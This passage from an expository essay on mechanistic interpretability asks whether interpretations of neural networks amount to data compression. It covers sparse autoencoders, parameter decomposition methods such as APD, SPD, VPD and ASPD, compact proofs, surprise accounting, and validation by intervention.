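A toy example from the same paper shows how the preferred dictionary depends on the inputs. A network adds one vector to its activations when property A is present and another when B is present. One possible dictionary has one feature for A and one for B. Another has three features that are never active together: "A only", "B only" and "both". The two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, but the second always has fewer active features on average. Researchers call this increase in the number of features *feature splitting* and usually regard it as a defect if the extra features add no new concept.

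Suppose A means that a text is in French and B means that it is about law. Each is true of 10% of the texts. If a feature is active with probability p, recording whether it is active takes an average of H(p) bits, where H is the entropy used earlier for intervention outcomes. The first dictionary therefore takes 2 × H(0.1) bits per text. The number of bits for the second depends on how often the two properties occur together.

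| Texts with both properties | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, as expected by chance | 0.938 bits | 0.954 bits |
| 8% | 0.938 bits | 0.685 bits |

Two features give the shorter code for ordinary texts, but three give the shorter code when most of the French texts in the collection are court rulings. The network's weights and its response to any given text are the same in both cases, so a researcher who reports that the network "has a feature for French law" would be reporting a fact about her collection of texts.

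Description length also depends on the codebook. Suppose 20% of texts mention animals and half of those mention birds. With separate features for "bird" and "other animal", the code takes 0.938 bits per text. A code that first sends whether "animal" is active, and sends whether "bird" is active only if "animal" is, takes 0.922 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues regard such hierarchies as a promising design for future autoencoders. A hierarchy never looks better when judged by the number of active features, because "animal" and "bird" are sometimes active together.

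For activations, the worry is largely justified. The dictionary does describe how this network represents the texts, since another network would represent them differently and could need a different dictionary. But an accurate reconstruction includes everything in the activations, even parts that later layers ignore, such as the hypothetical gender neuron with no outgoing connections. Ayonrinde and colleagues also allow error to be measured by how much the network's predictions get worse when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. With this measure, a feature that has no effect is not worth any bits. But the measure tests the active features as a group, and two dictionaries that give identical reconstructions will always get the same score.

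### Compressing weights

A program can compress a file of a network's weights without using any of the network's inputs, so the result depends only on the network and the codebook. But the result wouldn't show what any part of the network does. To say that one part completes emoticons, a researcher has to mention emoticons, so a useful interpretation has to depend partly on inputs.

*Parameter decomposition* writes the weights as a sum of components, such that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, derive their version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), from a code length. For each input, Alice lists the components the network uses. With C components in total, each one used adds

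log₂ C + α × rank

bits. The logarithm is the price of naming the component. The rank counts the independent directions that the component reads in each weight matrix, added up over the layers, and α is a number of bits per direction that the researcher chooses. Training approximates this length with two terms in the loss, one that penalises using many components and one that penalises high rank. A third term makes the components add up to the original weights.

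Input frequencies also affect this code. With 1,024 components and α = 8, a component of rank 1 takes 18 bits per use, so two that the network uses on 100 inputs each take 3,600 bits when listed separately. Merging them gives a component of rank 2, which takes 26 bits on every input that needs either part. If the two occur together on 80 inputs, the network uses the merged component on 120 inputs, which takes 3,120 bits, so merging is better. If they occur together on only 20, it uses the merged component on 180 inputs, which takes 4,680 bits, so they should stay separate. The result also depends on α. With α = 0, everything merges into a single component, the whole network, while a very large α makes every component rank 1.

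The later method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), has a loss that explicitly depends on how often each component matters. It penalises a component that matters half the time more than two components that each matter a quarter of the time. The reasoning is that errors in a frequently used component affect more inputs, so its weights need to be specified to more decimal places.

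A decomposition can sum exactly to a network's weights and still be only a description of the training data. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* shows how to construct one. Each training input gets its own component, a simple set of weights invented to produce the network's output on that input. One last component equals the original weights minus all the others, so the components sum to the network's weights. Each training input needs only one component. Constructing them requires no study of how the network works internally, and they would be useless on a new input.

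An ablation test excludes this decomposition, whereas requiring a short code and the correct sum does not. If the network doesn't use a component on some input, removing all or part of it, alone or with other unused components, should not change the output. In the invented decomposition, the components for other inputs cancel out only if all of them and the last component are present. Removing a random half would leave a large, meaningless set of weights that changes the output.

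There are too many combinations of components to test them all. APD estimates a component's importance from the network's derivatives. In *stochastic parameter decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), a small function predicts how much each component matters on each input. Training then removes random amounts of the components that the function marks as unimportant. VPD adds an adversarial search for the most damaging combination.

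These methods work well on toy networks whose mechanisms researchers already know. One such network encodes five input features in two dimensions and then reconstructs them, so each column of its weight matrix corresponds to one feature. Both APD and SPD recovered the columns. APD's components had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the true columns but were about 11% too short. SPD's components matched the true directions to three decimal places, and their lengths were within 1% of the true values.

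A harder toy network computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. APD and SPD both split the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 components, one for each function. APD also split the matrix applied to the neurons' outputs into about 100 components, but SPD found that this matrix acts as a single component of rank 50, which nearly every input uses in full. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that APD was wrong because it had to keep a preset number of components active.

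SPD can make a similar mistake. When the penalty for important components was too high, it split the output matrix into roughly one component per function. Changing the penalty changed the result, even though the weights and inputs stayed the same. But in an ablation test, the network reproduced its original outputs badly when components were randomly removed, which gave the researchers a reason to reject the split.

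### Decomposing language models

VPD was applied to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 rank-1 components stayed in use, and on average 205 of them mattered for each token. Keeping only the components marked as having any importance raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, the level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The ablation test gave mixed results. After 20 steps of adversarial search for a damaging combination of supposedly unimportant components, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, so ablating some combinations of these components drastically changes the predictions.

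In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) have since decomposed matrices from much larger models. They argue that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions and that the weights alone don't determine which one matches the mechanisms the model uses. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), therefore trains a sparse autoencoder and a weight decomposition together. Each feature in the autoencoder switches one weight component on or off.

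The researchers compared it with VPD on one matrix from each of three models. In the intruder test, a language model reads four texts on which one component is active and one on which another is active, then has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20. In the editing test, the researchers chose a feature from a separately trained autoencoder and deleted the components that most affected it. The score measures how selectively the deletion affected that feature, relative to deleting the same number of random components.

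| Model | Intruder test: ASPD | Intruder test: VPD | Editing: ASPD | Editing: VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 | 6.7 | 0.9 |

On the two larger models, VPD's components were recognisable at or barely above chance level, and editing them was no better than random. ASPD did clearly better on both tests. The comparison somewhat favours ASPD, because components score higher on both tests when they line up with patterns in activations, which is what ASPD trains for.

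ASPD also drops VPD's requirements on the sum of the components and on ablations, which helped make VPD a description of the weights. Cao and colleagues found that these requirements had mixed or negative effects. Without them, ASPD's components only have to reproduce the matrix's output on activations that occur in ordinary text. The worry therefore applies to ASPD almost as much as to sparse autoencoders, at least until someone tests the components it finds.

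Cao and colleagues did run such tests. In a decomposition of all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, they identified two components in one attention head. This head helps with indirect object identification by steering the model away from the repeated name. Deleting both components from the weights largely removed the head's characteristic attention pattern. This is good evidence for that pair, but it doesn't extend to the other 442,366 components.

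For weights, the worry is only partly justified. The inputs and the codebook affect the boundaries between components, but a description that doesn't reflect the network will fail if the components have to sum to the weights and survive ablation in many combinations.

### Compressing behaviour

The worry that interpretability claims reduce to data compression is strongest for a network's ordinary outputs, where it is entirely correct. Suppose Alice wants to send the outputs of a network that has learned hierarchical equality to someone who doesn't have the network. She can send the algorithm in about 9 bits, and the receiver can use it to compute all 81 outputs. Every other network that solves the task has the same outputs, and so the same shortest code, however it works inside.

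It is much weaker if the explanation has to derive the behaviour from the weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that had learned to output the largest of a few numbers, and turned explanations of them into mathematical proofs about their accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the method as a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A good explanation makes the guarantee high and the proof quick to check.

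The simplest proof consists of running the network on every possible input. Four numbers from 0 to 63 give about 16.8 million inputs, and the resulting guarantee is exact. A shorter proof has to use the network's structure. For instance, if the weights show that the network always attends most to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to, most inputs don't need a separate check. But the proof has to allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves out, which lowers the guarantee. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees.

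Proof length here means computing time. If it were measured in bits, a shorter proof than checking every input would be hard to find, because "run the network on everything" is a very short program, even though it explains nothing. A short interpretive map that takes a long time to run has the same problem, and a time limit helps in both cases.

An explanation of the wrong mechanism will usually fail in this method, because the program checks it against the model's weights. But a proof only has to establish accuracy on a stated set of inputs, so it may rely on the facts that are easiest to check and ignore the rest of the mechanism. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models, in which many features share the same neurons and interfere slightly with one another.

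The Alignment Research Center has proposed a looser standard, called *surprise accounting*, for explanations that predict a network's behaviour without proving anything about it. It adds the number of bits in the explanation to the number of bits of surprise that remain for someone who accepts it. Suppose a network gets all 81 hierarchical equality inputs right. Someone with no explanation might give each correct answer a probability of one half, so the result contains 81 bits of surprise. If a 30-bit explanation raises each probability to 95%, about 6 bits of surprise remain, and the total falls to about 36 bits.

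Surprise accounting is a two-part code, and it has the same weakness if we allow any explanation. The statement "the network computes hierarchical equality" takes about 9 bits and leaves no surprise, but it only restates the behaviour. An explanation of the network would have to derive the 95% from the weights. Surprise accounting therefore avoids the weakness only if we require every explanation to do this.

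### Does compression make a pattern real?

One reply to the worry is that nothing is wrong with describing data. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing them in full, whether or not anyone has found that description. One of his examples is the Game of Life, where tracking the moving shapes makes the grid much easier to predict. He uses the idea to defend talk of beliefs and desires. Such talk lets us predict each other's behaviour, and on his view that is enough for the pattern to be real, even if nothing in the brain looks like a list of beliefs.

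Dennett also accepts that two people may find different patterns in the same data. One may prefer a short description with many errors and the other a longer one with few, and there need not be any further fact about which is right. Similarly, for sparse autoencoders, the dictionary with two features and the dictionary with three could both describe real patterns. The dependence on input frequencies is then less of a problem, because a researcher no longer has to claim that her dictionary is the only correct one.

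But the reply is not enough for claims about mechanisms. The outputs of the And-Or and And-Or-And networks contain the same pattern, although researchers could tell the two networks apart by intervening with linear maps. Dennett's criterion can distinguish them only if the data include the effects of changing the activations. With such data, a short description of the pattern would also describe the mechanism, at least on a causal account of mechanisms. Whether compression is enough therefore depends heavily on which data the researcher collects.

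### One virtue among several

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view, that a good explanation needs more than compression. They motivate this with two studies, Chughtai et al. (2023) and Stander et al. (2024), which proposed incompatible mechanisms for what appeared to be the same model. Both explanations looked sound, and the field had no agreed way to choose between them.

On their account, an explanation must first be *valid*, meaning that it concerns the network itself, refers to things that exist in it, traces a chain of causes step by step, and makes predictions that could turn out false. They compare only valid explanations by their *explanatory virtues*, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Simplicity is one virtue. Others include accuracy, success on data that wasn't available when the explanation was made, and the use of general laws.

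Several of these virtues turn out to be code lengths in other words. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation E *hard to vary* if no small change to it increases

log Accuracy(E) − k(E),

where Accuracy(E) is the probability that E gives to the data and k(E) is its complexity. With logarithms to base 2 and k in bits, this is the length of the two-part code with a minus sign in front. So an explanation is hard to vary when no small edit would make its two-part code shorter. The lookup table for the four-input network barely qualifies, because deleting an entry leaves the total unchanged. Another virtue, *co-explanation*, is the number of bits saved by encoding all the observations together instead of one at a time.

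The list of virtues is therefore less of an alternative to compression than it first appears. It mainly adds the conditions for validity and the requirement of success on new data, which exclude the bad cases. A parasite feature, for example, can have a short code, fit the data well and be hard to vary, but it still fails to trace the causes that normally produce the network's output.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that description length makes sparse autoencoders' explanations unique. The example with A and B gives a reason to doubt this. A code may select one dictionary once the inputs, error tolerance and codebook are fixed, but another researcher could reasonably fix them differently. In the same paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call finding the right measure of simplicity an open question for interpretability.

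### Searching by length and testing by intervention

On a third view, code length is only a way of finding candidates. Researchers look for short descriptions because there are too many long ones to try, then accept or reject each candidate based on what happens when they change the network. The best interpretation on this view is a short description that has passed this test. It need not be the shortest, since a longer description can replace a short one that fails.

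The evidence fits this position best. When Méloux and colleagues tested metrics on systems with known explanations, the information-theoretic metrics missed errors that interventions detected. Parameter decomposition needs ablations to exclude components that merely memorise inputs. A manual edit in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* shows how the two steps work together. Decomposition had found a component that was active when the model was about to complete an emoticon. The researchers changed the component's output direction to favour the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons with an "o". They had chosen an easy case, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better, with fewer side effects. But the edit worked because they had correctly identified what the component does.

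The results of interventions are data too, so a researcher who uses them is still compressing data. This doesn't undermine interpretability claims, because the data record what the network does when someone changes its parts, and different weights would usually give different results. It is a problem only if the interventions are so few, or so similar, that a wrong description can fit them all, as happened when non-linear maps matched And-Or-And to a network trained to run And-Or.

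The search can also fail before testing begins. If the codebook assigns the right interpretation a very long description, the researcher may never try it, and no intervention will reveal that she missed it.

A test can be too strict as well as too weak. In some theoretical networks, many circuits share the same neurons, and each inactive circuit adds a little noise to the output. This noise normally cancels out, but an opponent free to ablate any circuits could remove only those whose noise is negative. The remaining noise would then add up and change the answer, even though the description of the active circuits was correct in every ordinary sense. VPD therefore limits its opponent during evaluation to one choice of ablations for a whole batch of texts, which makes it hard to exploit the noise on any single text. The VPD paper doesn't settle how much robustness to demand. It suggests asking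 which ablations someone might realistically perform, such as removing a model's knowledge of biology, and whether the description still holds for the inputs that person cares about.
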